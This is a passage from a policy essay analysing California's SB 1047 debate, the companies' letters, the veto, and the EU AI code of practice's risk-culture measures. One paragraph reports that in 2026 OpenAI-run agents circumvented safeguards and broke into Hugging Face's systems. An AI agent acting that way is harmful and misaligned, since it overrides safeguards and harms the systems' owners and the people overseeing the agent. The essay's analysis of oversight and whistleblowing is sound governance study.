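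The test records would have been the most useful of these, because a state expert or a rival laboratory could have rerun the tests. But the bill gave the public no right to see them. The Attorney General would have received the outcome of the company's risk assessment in its annual statement, but would probably have needed a lawsuit to obtain the underlying results.

In the annual statement, the signing officer had to describe which materials they had reviewed and how they had checked compliance, and to assess the risk that following the SSP would not be enough to prevent a critical harm. Requiring a description of the review would have helped in the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, where executives had signed terms they later said they had not known about. An officer who signed without reading would have had to make up a review, which is riskier than claiming to have overlooked a clause.

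The audit came closest to examining culture. The auditor had to assess the company's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible for compliance. An organisation chart shows whom the company designated, but to find out whether those people have any power, an auditor would have to ask whether they had ever stopped anything and what happened to them afterwards.

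The bill also protected employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. This provision met the "Right to Warn" signatories' complaint that ordinary whistleblower protection covers only illegal acts. The provision did not protect anyone who went to a journalist or an independent expert body. California already had a partial precedent in the Silenced No More Act of 2022, which lets workers discuss discrimination and harassment despite a non-disclosure agreement, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

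The Attorney General could have enforced these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer would have faced a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million, plus damages. A developer that had skipped an audit but not yet endangered anyone would not have paid that penalty, but the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

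### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed it in June, an SSP had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance. The version that passed instead required the developer to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

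The first standard depends on the result, so a developer cannot honestly give the assurance if no existing test can rule out a danger, however hard it has tried. The second comes from negligence law and requires a developer to take the precautions a sensible person in its position would have taken. A developer can meet it and still release a model that later causes a disaster, provided nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee it.

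Reasonable care is easier for a court to judge because the court can compare one company with another. The final bill would have had courts weigh factors including the quality of a company's SSP, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how it compared with the SSPs of developers of similarly powerful models. Published SSPs would have made that comparison possible. If practices were poor across the industry, the comparison would set a low standard. However, the bill called these factors "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

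The June version also proposed a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have accredited auditors, reviewed developers' annual certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and published anonymised safety reports. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor to release a covered model. The final bill dropped the Division and the auditor's certificate. It brought the first audits forward to 2026, but removed the plan for anonymised reports, which might have shown the public what was going wrong across the industry.

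### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic did not support SB 1047 as it stood in July, but in a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee it offered to do so if the legislature made a long list of amendments (Anthropic, 2024). Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, wrote that the private sector lacked "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively" and that regulation should therefore provide some. This suggests that Anthropic did not consider a good safety culture sufficient protection.

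Dempsey described SSPs as "broadly similar in spirit" to the RSP and to the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Magic. Sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Anthropic had by then applied the RSP to two major product launches, and considered it effective and a reasonable burden for any company rich enough to train a covered model.

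Anthropic's evidence that the policy worked was thin. The same letter acknowledged that AI systems at the time were in most cases not yet capable of catastrophic harm. Two launches of models that probably could not have caused a catastrophe show that a company can carry out the procedure, but not that the procedure would stop a dangerous model. Outsiders also had only Anthropic's word that the policy had worked.

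Dempsey also reported that Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting and refining the RSP, and that applying it to the first launch still "uncovered many ambiguities". He concluded that the field needed experimentation, and that a state agency with no experience of building such models would probably do worse. This is a fair argument, because a legislature should hesitate to fix a policy's contents in law if the people who wrote it are unsure what it requires when they first apply it.

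But ambiguity also makes a voluntary policy harder to rely on. Someone at the company had to decide what each unclear passage meant, perhaps close to a launch date, and outsiders could not see whether they chose the stricter reading or the more convenient one. Dempsey did not say what the ambiguities were. A dated list of them, with Anthropic's reading of each and the reason for it, would have been good evidence, and the state could have required such a list without dictating any safety measures.

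Anthropic wanted to replace most pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties for inadequate precautions before any damage has occurred, with what it called deterrence. The proposal had three main parts:

1. Every company that spends more than $100 million on training a model must publish an SSP, but the state should neither prescribe nor enforce what is in it.
2. Before any harm, the state may act only if a company fails to develop, publish or implement an SSP, makes materially false statements about it, or creates an imminent catastrophic risk.
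3. After a catastrophe, the quality of the SSP helps to determine whether the company took reasonable care, and so whether it is liable.

Dempsey defended the third part with an analogy. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, he argued, courts rightly do not blame the manufacturer, which could not have prevented it. A developer can train an AI model to refuse, so in his view the developer has a duty to investigate dangerous uses and take reasonable measures against them. He added that the approach should appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could decline to take precautions at their own peril. The deterrence proposal therefore relies on people at a company fearing a lawsuit, whether or not they are sincere about safety.

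Some of the requested amendments would have given outsiders less evidence. Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, because a short deadline would distract the people handling it. It asked the bill to loosen its requirements for precise, independently reproducible tests, because training can last for months and nobody can list every later test in advance. It also wanted to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements or breaches of the SSP, and to exclude contractors, so that staff could not use the protection to leak trade secrets over unrelated grievances.

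The last of these requests fits badly with the rest of the proposal. If the company alone decides what goes into an SSP, the most important thing an employee might report is that the SSP itself is too weak. Under Anthropic's amendment, SB 1047 would not have protected an employee who reported this while the company was faithfully following its SSP.

### The August amendments and a second letter

In mid-August, the Appropriations Committee passed the bill with changes meant to make it more acceptable to technology companies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Anthropic got roughly half of the changes it had requested.

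| | June version | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the SSP | Reasonable assurance | Content left to the company; quality counts after a catastrophe | Reasonable care; quality counts in court |
| State body | Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | None | No Division; a nine-member board approves the Government Operations Agency's rules |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
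| Reports by staff that the bill protects | Breaches of the bill | False statements and breaches of the SSP | Breaches of the bill and unreasonable risks |

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. Anthropic (2024) still objected to the short deadline for incident reports, to whistleblower provisions that it thought people could abuse, and to a requirement that cloud providers identify customers who buy enough computing power to train a covered model.

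Amodei had two further concerns about enforcement before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could still seek a court order over any part of the bill, and the Government Operations Agency could now write binding rules for auditors. The agency's guidance on SSPs was not binding, but auditors had to check compliance with the whole bill, including its vague language about reasonable care. The state might therefore have prescribed safety measures by telling auditors what to look for. Amodei thought this probably would not happen, but the ambiguous wording worried him.

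Amodei wrote more frankly than Dempsey about what outsiders could not see. He said that many companies had detailed safety plans, but the public and lawmakers had "no way to verify adherence to these plans" or the results of the tests. Nothing stopped a company from making misleading statements about either. He also conceded that transparency alone could let companies declare "very weak" practices and face only public disapproval, so he wanted liability as well.

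### What OpenAI asked lawmakers to rely on

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. The company argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate the most capable models, because weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security and the relevant experts work for the federal government. It added that these experts are scarce and that states competing for them would spread them too thin. Kwon also warned that the law would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

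Kwon supported the bill's aim of safe development and appealed briefly to company policies. He pointed to the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House, which he wrote had "reinforced our existing practices" and made AI systems more trustworthy overall. He did not ask legislators to rely on the attitudes of OpenAI's staff. That argument would have been awkward, because Jan Leike had resigned three months earlier and criticised the company's safety culture.

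Wiener answered that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). This was slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to state officials enforcing the SSPs, but he did not claim that any test or record the bill required was a bad idea. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the claim that companies would leave the state a "tired argument", since the law would apply to anyone who offered services to Californians, wherever they were headquartered.

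His main reply was that the bill "asks large AI labs to do what they've already committed to doing", as quoted in *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress*. The Assembly committee had also observed that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". On this view, the law would require little extra of companies that were keeping their promises, and was needed for any that were not.

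The argument is strong but incomplete. A company can intend to run every test it has promised and still object to a state official deciding in court whether the tests were good enough. A promise the company may revise next year is also less of a burden than a statutory duty with audits and penalties. Kwon's letter would have been more useful if OpenAI had made this case in detail, as Anthropic did.

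Two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), replied in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they "lost trust" that it would develop them safely, honestly and responsibly. They argued that the main difference between the bill and the voluntary commitments was that the bill would force companies to show the public that they were keeping their commitments.

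They cited incidents to justify their loss of trust. Their claim that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own internal safety procedures is the most useful to a regulator, because it concerns a formal control and a particular decision. An auditor with the approval records could confirm or refute it. They also quoted Leike's remark about OpenAI's safety culture, which no auditor could check in the same way. They concluded that only the absence of truly dangerous systems had prevented a catastrophe, a judgment that a reader who trusted OpenAI's present management could reject.

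In September, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta joined them by signing a statement in support of the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 names, including Leike and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Thirty-seven signatories worked at companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta.

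Those 37 took some risk by contradicting their employers, at least if they signed under their own names. Their concern did not decide what their companies did. Fifteen people at OpenAI supported the law, but the company lobbied against it.

### Other objections and the veto

Many opponents of the bill did not object to how companies manage catastrophic risk. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's technological lead. Fortune reported that eight members of Congress urged a veto and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

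Defenders of open models, which anyone can download and modify, had more specific objections. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier" and noted that safety researchers depend on such models. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, the AI Alliance, an industry group, objected that the bill required a shutdown mechanism without explaining how one could work for a model that others had already downloaded.

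The final text resolved the objection about shutdowns by limiting the requirement to models and copies that the developer controlled. The other worry remained, because a developer's duty of care extended to modified copies, including some whose safeguards other people had removed. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for such changes and block them, but one that publishes its model cannot. The law would therefore have burdened open developers most, even if this difference reflects a real danger.

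Supporters thought the bill was modest. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" because it included no licensing regime.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for his veto. He argued that the bill could create "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the model was deployed in a high-risk setting. Finally, he wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

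Newsom did not cite trust in the companies as a reason for his veto, and he did not write that the laboratories were responsible, that their staff cared about safety or that their voluntary policies were adequate. He contradicted some of the opponents' arguments by writing that safety protocols "must be adopted", that there must be severe and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. A veto message contains only the reasons that a governor chooses to publish, so other considerations may have influenced him, but this one does not show that he relied on the companies' good character.

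His first ground has some force, because training cost is a crude proxy for danger and people might well relax if they heard that the state had regulated AI. But the argument supports a wider law, or an additional one, at least as well as it supports no law. His second ground fits the bill's purpose poorly. A general-purpose model that can help someone make a biological weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window, so the developer cannot rely on the setting to reveal the danger.

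Much of the evidence being demanded was inside the companies. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared. Test records and incident reports of the kind SB 1047 required would have eased this dilemma. A legislature that declines to collect them because it lacks evidence may still lack it a year later.

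Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). Newsom convened an expert working group, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025.

### Who appealed to culture

In the debate over SB 1047, safety culture was a more useful argument for a company's critics than for the company. The phrase "safety culture" appears in the letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo, who quoted Leike's complaint as a reason to pass the law, but not in Anthropic's two letters, OpenAI's letter or the veto message.

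Anthropic came closest to citing its safety culture in its own favour. Dempsey wrote that the company took catastrophic risks "very seriously" and cared deeply about making AI beneficial. Amodei described Anthropic as a developer that invests heavily in safety, and thought it important to "systematize and incentivize this attitude" across the industry. Neither man asked legislators to accept these claims about the company's values in place of enforcement, and Amodei evidently did not expect every competitor to have the same attitude to safety already, since he wanted it incentivized.

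The companies instead asked lawmakers to rely on things that were easier to examine. Anthropic cited developers' technical knowledge, the immaturity of the science and policies already in use. OpenAI cited federal expertise and voluntary commitments. An outsider could ask whether the state could hire competent staff, whether experts agreed on how to test for a dangerous capability, and whether a company had kept a published commitment. Only the last question required access that outsiders lacked, and the disputed duties in SB 1047 largely concerned providing that access.

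Anthropic's proposal still required some trust. If the state may not question the contents of an SSP before a catastrophe, the public has to rely on the judgment of the company that writes it. Anthropic could reply that this is trust in the company's competence and fear of liability rather than in its good intentions. That is a better basis for trust, but outsiders would still have to wait to learn whether it was justified.

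### Deterrence before the harm occurs

Deterrence works well when whoever might do harm expects to pay for it, but it can fail when the harm is a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would reduce the chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth $250 million to society, so the company ought to take it. But if the company could pay only $2 billion before going bankrupt, the precaution saves it just $10 million in expected liability, and a manager who considered only the company's losses would refuse it. The larger the disaster, the smaller the share of the damage that the threat of a lawsuit can make a company take into account.

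The proposal would also have given officials few ways to discover that a company was not following its SSP. Outsiders could have read and criticised the SSP, and the state could have acted on a violation. But Dempsey proposed to abolish the Frontier Model Division, which accredited the auditors in the June version, and he did not mention audits. Officials would have had to rely on incident reports and employees, and employees' testimony about OpenAI had tended to come late.

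Anthropic's timetable made the gap more serious. Amodei thought that serious misuse of AI systems might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that practices might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. On those estimates, companies could have been building dangerous models for a year or more before the state had any authority over the quality of their precautions. He suggested ways to narrow the gap, such as private regulators or the regulation of insurance. Insurers have a reason to inspect companies before a disaster because they would have to pay for the damage.

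In 2026, agents run by OpenAI circumvented safeguards and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, cites the attack in calling for an independently verified agreement to slow development. A company would arguably have had to report such an event within 72 hours under SB 1047, and within 15 days under Anthropic's version. But the attack fell far short of a catastrophe as the bill defined one. The part of the deterrence proposal that examines the quality of a company's SSP would therefore not have applied, even though a near miss like this is when outsiders would most want to know whether the plan had been any good.

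Prescriptive rules also have failings. Suppose that in 2024 the state had required every developer to give its models a fixed set of exam questions about dangerous viruses. A company could have passed every year without testing what its models do when they work unsupervised for days, and its compliance reports would have shown no problem. Dempsey feared "locking the industry in" to poor practices, and that danger is real when the people who write the rules know less than the people who must follow them. Staff who spend their time satisfying an outdated test also have less time to work on newer dangers.

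This objection applies much more to the June version than to the final bill. As thezvi pointed out in *Guide to SB 1047*, the final bill let each developer design its own tests, and the state's guidance on preventing harm was advisory. Most of the duties that would have produced evidence also prescribed no safety method. A state can require a dated plan, a repeatable record of tests and a prompt report of incidents without knowing which test is best. Requiring the wrong safety measure may make a disaster more likely, while a poorly designed record wastes some of a company's effort on paperwork.

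Anthropic therefore had a good case for resisting state control over the content of SSPs, but a weaker case for requesting less reproducible tests and narrower protection for whistleblowers. An immature science is a good reason to let companies experiment with their precautions, and also a reason to keep careful records, because otherwise nobody outside the company can learn from failed experiments.

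## The EU code of practice: writing risk culture into a compliance document

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's bill SB 1047. Article 55 gives little detail on how companies should meet these requirements, so Article 56 provides for a code of practice that does.

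Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, organised the work. After three drafts, the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, includes a duty that SB 1047 lacked. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign "will promote a healthy risk culture". Most of the companies that left safety culture out of their main arguments to Californian lawmakers have since signed up to this measure.

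Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty than other routes. A company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must prove compliance another way. Samwald and colleagues add that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

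### How culture got into the text

Under the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), published in November 2024, companies would make an executive responsible for systemic risk and arrange board-level oversight, for example through a risk committee. Once a year, each company would assess whether its safety framework was adequate and whether it had followed it, and present the result to its board. None of the draft's 22 measures was about risk culture, judging by their titles, and the eight measures on governance did not mention it.

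Some commenters on this draft suggested that the code should foster a healthy risk culture. In response, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published in December, said that companies "are encouraged" to promote one. The sentence mentioned tone from the top, open challenge and rewards for staff who behave cautiously or flag risks. The draft also introduced performance indicators, examples of facts that would show a company had kept a commitment, but included none specifically for culture. The indicators for the allocation of responsibility included a chief risk officer with enough staff and an internal audit team that reported directly to the board's risk or audit committee.

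One of the December indicators was that the directors who oversee risk receive at least everything the company documents for the AI Office. This would have helped directors in the position of OpenAI's old board. Under the looser wording of the final code, people with responsibilities for risk should get appropriate access to information.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025, turned encouragement into a duty by stating that companies "shall promote a healthy risk culture", and it listed five example signs of one. But the drafters also removed every performance indicator from the code. They explained that some companies had read the indicators as compulsory, which was never the intention, and that many had asked which existing standards they could use to show compliance. A company would therefore have satisfied the culture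 measure by following the relevant parts of general risk-management standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) or America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it could have done so without giving the AI Office any information about how its staff behave.

In the final text the standards are gone and the five signs have become seven.

| Text | Duty to promote a healthy risk culture | How a company could show it | Staff who report risks |
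|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None among the governance measures | Not applicable | A general promise of reporting channels and protection |
| December 2024 | Encouraged | No indicator | A separate commitment with six indicators |
| March 2025 | Required | Five example signs, or an ISO or NIST standard | A separate commitment not to retaliate |
| July 2025 | Required | Seven example indicators | Two of the seven indicators |

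The code's standard for a healthy culture is less demanding than the one the IAEA's advisers wrote for nuclear power, which makes safety an overriding priority. The March draft said the people in charge of risk should not be inappropriately risk-seeking, risk-ignorant or risk-averse, and the final version asks for "a reasoned and balanced approach". An executive who weighs a small chance of catastrophe against a launch date and decides to launch may well meet that standard. The wording is closer to how bankers talk about risk, since a bank has to take some to make money. It also makes the duty harder to enforce, because an official who thinks a launch was reckless has to show that the company struck the wrong balance, not just that it put something else before safety.

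### Who answers for what

Measure 8.1, on allocating responsibility, is much easier to check. It follows the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model, which the code's second and third drafts mentioned by name. The first line is operational management, whose work creates the risk. The second is a risk function that monitors the first, and the third is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

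In Samwald and colleagues' version of this for AI companies, the executives who run research or product development own the risks of the models they build. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them and must not also run research or products. A chief audit executive or someone similar, helped by an internal audit team, gives the board assurance about the whole process. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees that process. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

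Suppose the head of product wants to launch a model on Friday, but the chief risk officer's team finds that one of the tests of whether the model helps with cyberattacks is incomplete. The team records its objection, and the head of product has to answer it or wait. Some months later, the auditors pick a few launches, including this one, and check what happened to each objection. The scheme works only if the team is willing to object and the auditors can choose which launches to examine. When it works, it leaves a record that outsiders can check.

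A company that makes all four of these arrangements, as far as they suit its risks, is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1. The company therefore knows what it has to do, and an official can check its organisation chart against the list. But the chart does not show whether the people on it have any power, which SB 1047's auditors would have had to assess.

Measure 8.2 requires the board and senior management to oversee whether the people responsible for systemic risk get enough resources, including computing power. If a signatory today refused a safety team computing power, as OpenAI did with the Superalignment team, the AI Office could ask about it, provided the team had an assigned role in managing the company's systemic risks. The measure sets no minimum share, so any dispute would be over how much is "appropriate".

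Measure 8.3 contains no presumption. It lists seven "examples of indicators" joined by "and/or", so a company can claim a healthy culture based on two of them, or on something that is not on the list. The AI Office need not accept that a company's culture is healthy even if the company meets all seven.

There is a decent argument for leaving open what counts as compliance. If meeting six of the seven items guaranteed it, companies would aim for six, and the measure would become the sort of checklist that the IAEA's advisers wanted to avoid. The AI Office also has a standard to apply, because Measure 8.3 requires "appropriate measures" and the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. But the glossary defines best practice as what the developers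 of these models accept as best, so if none of them runs a serious staff survey, an official will struggle to argue that running one is best practice.

### What each indicator would let an outsider see

The seven indicators differ a good deal in the evidence they could produce, so they are listed below roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Evidence it could leave | Who sees it without making a request |
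|---|---|---|
| Telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year | The policy and the dated notices | Staff; everyone, if the company publishes the policy |
| Anonymous surveys with good results | Questions, response rates and answers | Managers, and staff if managers share the results |
| Reporting channels that staff use and managers act on | A log of reports, replies and actions | Whoever runs the channel |
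| Incentives and independence for staff who assess risk | Bonus rules, pay decisions, reporting lines | Personnel managers and the board |
| Clear communication and challenge of decisions | Minutes and messages that record objections and answers | People who took part |
| Tone from the top | Leaders' messages and briefings about the safety framework | Staff |
| No retaliation against people who inform the authorities | Personnel files, exit agreements, lawsuits | The people affected and their managers; the public, if a case reaches court |

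Anyone can read a published whistleblower policy, but it probably reveals the least about how people behave. It is mainly useful for comparison with other documents. If a company promises on its website that staff may report dangers freely, but its exit agreement puts their equity at risk for doing so, an official who has both texts can see the contradiction without interviewing anyone.

Surveys measure culture more directly. Samwald and colleagues suggest that survey results should show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know where to raise them and understand the company's framework. But a high percentage could mislead if many staff don't respond. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 staff, 600 of them answer, and 540 say they are comfortable raising concerns. The company can truthfully report 90%, but the share among all staff could be anywhere from 54% to 94%,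 depending on the 400 who did not reply. Staff who distrust their managers may also distrust an anonymous form and so not reply.

A company-wide average can also hide problems in a small team. If 25 of the 30 people who test models for dangerous capabilities were afraid to object, they would make up only 2.5% of a workforce of 1,000 and would barely change the overall figure. An official would therefore need the questions, the response rate and a breakdown by team, though a breakdown of very small teams would put anonymity at risk. Measure 8.3 mentions none of these. Whether good survey results predict safe operation is a separate question, and the nuclear industry has a longer record on it.

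The number of reports that staff file is also ambiguous. Staff who file 40 reports in a year may work at a more dangerous laboratory than staff who file four, or they may trust the channel more. Managers' responses are easier to interpret. If managers answered 35 of the 40 reports within two weeks and changed a test or a launch date after six of them, reports affect the company's decisions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have given officials much of this information, because its whistleblowing indicators included a record of AI-related reports by type of concern, the time to the first response and the time until the company acted. These were removed in March along with the other indicators, leaving the provision that reports should be "acted upon appropriately".

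The indicator about incentives also lost the part that was easiest to check. The December and March drafts mentioned rewards for cautious behaviour and for flagging risks internally, which an official could look for in a bonus scheme. The final version instead refers to incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. It does add that staff who assess risk should be independent enough to do so without bias. This is an improvement, and a regulator can partly confirm that independence by checking reporting lines and pay decisions. For example, a regulator could see a problem if the head of product set the bonuses of the people who test the product, without needing to know what anyone at the company believes.

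The code now illustrates "tone from the top" with the example of leaders clearly communicating the company's framework to staff. A chief executive can do that with one email, so it is little evidence that leaders take risk seriously.

Challenge is more promising, because Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of the "key decisions" they make in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and to show them to the AI Office on request. If the record of a release decision includes who objected and what answer they got, it is good evidence of whether challenge is possible. But the measure does not require companies to record dissent, so a company could write that a committee approved a model on 3 March and leave out that two members had wanted to wait.

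Retaliation is the hardest to deal with, because a company has to prove that it did not happen. Very few people report dangers to the authorities, so comparing their later promotions with their colleagues' would prove little either way. If they reported anonymously, the company cannot know whose files to produce. Officials are more likely to find evidence of retaliation, in a lawsuit or an exit agreement, than to confirm that there was none.

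### Protection for people who report

Whistleblower protection changed more between drafts than anything else in this part of the code. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed companies to appropriate whistleblowing channels and protections, and asked them to tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints if one was operating. Many commenters wanted more, so the December draft repeated the main requirements of the EU's whistleblower directive: an impartial person to handle reports, an acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months, proper records and a ban on retaliation.

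Others then objected that a paraphrase of the directive might differ from the original and create legal confusion. Civil society organisations and several small companies wanted to keep a reference to the directive. Another concern was that it does not apply to developers with fewer than 50 employees. In March, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* responded with Commitment II.13, which it called a "modest" requirement that companies not retaliate against any worker who gave the AI Office or a national authority information about systemic risks.

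Commitment II.13 was short but valuable because it covered information about systemic risks whether or not anyone had broken a rule, whereas the directive covers reports of infringements of the AI Act. The "Right to Warn" signatories had complained in 2024 about the lack of protection for people who report risks that break no rule.

In the final text, non-retaliation is the seventh example indicator under Measure 8.3. The wording is more detailed than in the March draft, listing dismissal, demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile working environments. It also covers "any person" who passes on what they learned while working for the company, which would include a contractor or a researcher in San Francisco, for whom a European directive may be of little help. But the provision is weaker, because every signatory promised non-retaliation in the March draft, and the final text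 makes it one of several signs of a healthy culture. A company that punished an employee for warning the AI Office about a lawful but dangerous practice would do badly on this indicator but could still cite the other six.

The new sentence is also unclear about the press. It protects people "publishing or providing information" to competent authorities, and "publishing" could include public warnings or only information given to officials. The directive still applies to reports of breaches of the Act regardless of the code, as the chapter's recitals acknowledge.

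### What companies and their critics argued about

The drafting documents contain much more argument about outside testers than about culture. According to the drafters' notes in the December draft, companies said that there were too few qualified evaluators, that external assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that a strict mandate might become "a de facto pre-approval regime". Other participants still insisted on mandatory external testing before release.

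The drafters sought a compromise. The December draft required outside assessors only if a company could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The stricter March draft required independent assessment of every model above the threshold unless the model was similar to one already known to be safe enough, and it gave companies until November 2025 to find assessors. The final version still calls for independent evaluators unless one of two conditions holds, and a company that uses none must justify this in its report on the model to the AI Office.

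*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that external assessment should be optional. It pointed out that the AI Act's recitals allow internal or external testing, that the science of evaluation is young, and that there is no agreed way to tell a good external test from a bad one. The shortage of evaluators was a fair point in spring 2025, but it is a better argument for a transition period, which the March draft already had, than for permanently leaving the choice to the companies.

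The paper also wanted companies to report only confirmed serious incidents and no near misses. The final text partly adopts this. The March draft would have had companies report any known near miss that came before a serious incident. The final text mentions near misses only as an example of the patterns companies should report when those patterns seem connected with a serious incident. A company may still have to reassess its framework or update its report on a model because of near misses. The change was a loss for anyone interested in culture, because a laboratory's habit of noticing and writing down what almost went wrong is one of the few parts of its culture that produces documents every week.

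Companies generally asked for flexibility. The trade group SIIA, which represents nearly 400 businesses, had warned at the start that rigid transparency rules might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve associations found the third draft's reporting obligations still too cumbersome. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, welcomed a shift in the safety rules from prescribed methods towards results. On the day the final code appeared, Bitkom (2025) also complained that its duties to carry out checks were very extensive but vaguely worded. Freedom from prescribed methods is hard to combine with precise wording, because drafters who may not prescribe a method will often end up with phrases like "healthy risk culture".

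In March, seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. The drafters had also weakened the duty to publish, to stay closer to the text of the Act. The December draft would have required companies to publish at least redacted versions of their frameworks and model reports. The March draft required this only where publication was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

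The industry paper asks for changes to external assessment, near misses, evaluators' qualifications, languages and the list of risks, but it never mentions the culture measure. Companies usually oppose duties they expect to be burdensome, so the omission suggests that the measure was not expected to change much. However, one paper cannot represent a whole industry, and some participants did find the wider commitment on responsibility too prescriptive.

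### Who signed

By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them because the Commission describes it as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety chapter, so it has accepted Measure 8.3 but has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

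Meta and the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a personal web page about the drafting, records that Meta refused to sign.

Whether a company signed the code is a poor basis for judging its safety culture. A company can decline because its lawyers dislike the copyright chapter, and one with a poor culture can sign because the code offers the easiest route to compliance. OpenAI, whose former staff had publicly criticised its safety culture, and Anthropic, which describes itself as investing heavily in safety, made the same promise in Measure 8.3.

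### What the AI Office can demand

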